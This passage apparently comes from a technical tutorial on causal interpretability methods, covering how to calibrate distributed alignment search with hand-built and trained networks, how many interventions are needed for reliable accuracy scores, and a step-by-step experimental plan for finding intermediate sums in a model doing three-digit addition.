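An untrained network can show that a method succeeds too easily. Testing whether it also fails too easily requires a network known to contain the steps. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand-setting the weights of a small network that checks whether pairs of inputs match. Two units in its first layer have equal values when the first pair matches and unequal values when it doesn't.

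This network can be used to calibrate a test. Let the first pair be (1, 0) in the base and (0, 1) in the source, which sets the two units to (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. The two values in the pair differ in both inputs, so the algorithm predicts that a swap won't change the answer. Swapping both units gives that result. Swapping only the first gives (0, 0), which the next layer treats as a match, and the final answer flips. A method that swaps single neurons would therefore reject an algorithm that the network provably carries out.

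Researchers can also train a network to contain a step. In interchange intervention training, they choose which coordinates should hold P, make the same swaps as in DAS, and adjust the network's own weights until its answers match the algorithm's. The trained network then has P in a known place. If DAS can't find P there, its failure to find P in an ordinary network is no evidence against P. If DAS does find it, the result is less informative, since a network trained this way may store P more neatly than an ordinary one would.

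Ordinary networks also have built-in controls. Each input number is certainly present in the early layers, and in the GPT-2 experiments, the search recovered X, Y and Z almost perfectly there, so it worked at least for simple values.

### How many swaps are enough

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with a different source of error, which is that researchers usually report a score from a sample of swaps with no margin of uncertainty. The proposal treats IIA and patching scores as averages over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. For any score between 0 and 1, a margin of ±ε at confidence 1 − δ requires at most

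$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

randomly chosen swaps. A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 swaps, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

This holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good will overstate it. Asiaee also gives intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks, but they are wider. After 738 swaps, the simplest version has a margin of about 11 points instead of 5. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, if they weight the results to match the original mix.

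The guarantee applies only to the chosen mix of swaps. When the task is adding three digits, for example, an irrelevant site scores 6.7% over random pairs but zero if the mix leaves out pairs with the same X + Y. A confidence interval also cannot reveal that a map is too flexible, because such a map can give even an untrained network a precisely measured IIA of 100%. For three digits, you can avoid sampling by running all one million pairs.

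### An order of experiments for three numbers

The following sequence starts with tests that need only ordinary runs of the network. Each later step takes more work and depends on the earlier ones.

1. Keep the prompts that the network answers correctly, and set aside every prompt with certain values of X + Y.
2. Train probes for X + Y at all 72 sites. Compare them with the same probes on a plain list of the digits and on an untrained network. Use the results to choose where to look, and don't rule out any site yet.
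3. Swap whole states at every site, first between prompts that share Z and then between prompts that share X and Y. This shows where information about each part of the problem affects the answer.
4. Run DAS on X in an early layer and on P in a network trained to contain it. If either fails, fix the method before going on.
5. Run DAS for X, Y, X + Y, Y + Z and X + Z, with several numbers of dimensions and several starting points. Score the sums set aside in step 1, count only swaps that should change the answer, and check that no direction has a larger effect than the whole state.
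6. Follow each prompt through the layers to see whether swaps of X alone and of Y alone stop working at a single layer.
7. Swap between 2+3, 1+4 and 0+5, which should leave all probabilities almost unchanged. Then move the activity in small steps from the state for a sum of 5 to the state for a sum of 6. A discrete variable should produce a sudden change between "9" and "10", and a graded one a steady shift.
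8. Hold P fixed and change the first two digits. If the answer follows them, look for the other path, and repeat the test with both paths fixed.
9. Block attention between Z and the first two numbers until the layer where P is complete. If the answers survive, the second addition can wait for the first. If they don't, use swaps to look for Y + Z or an early estimate of the whole answer in the layers before P is complete, since blocking attention can also do damage of its own.

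Step 3 can end the search early. If swapping the whole state at a site never changes the answer, a direction that DAS later finds there is more likely to be an illusion than an intermediate sum. The exception is a value stored in several places, so before giving up on a site, one should swap it together with the other sites that carry the same numbers.
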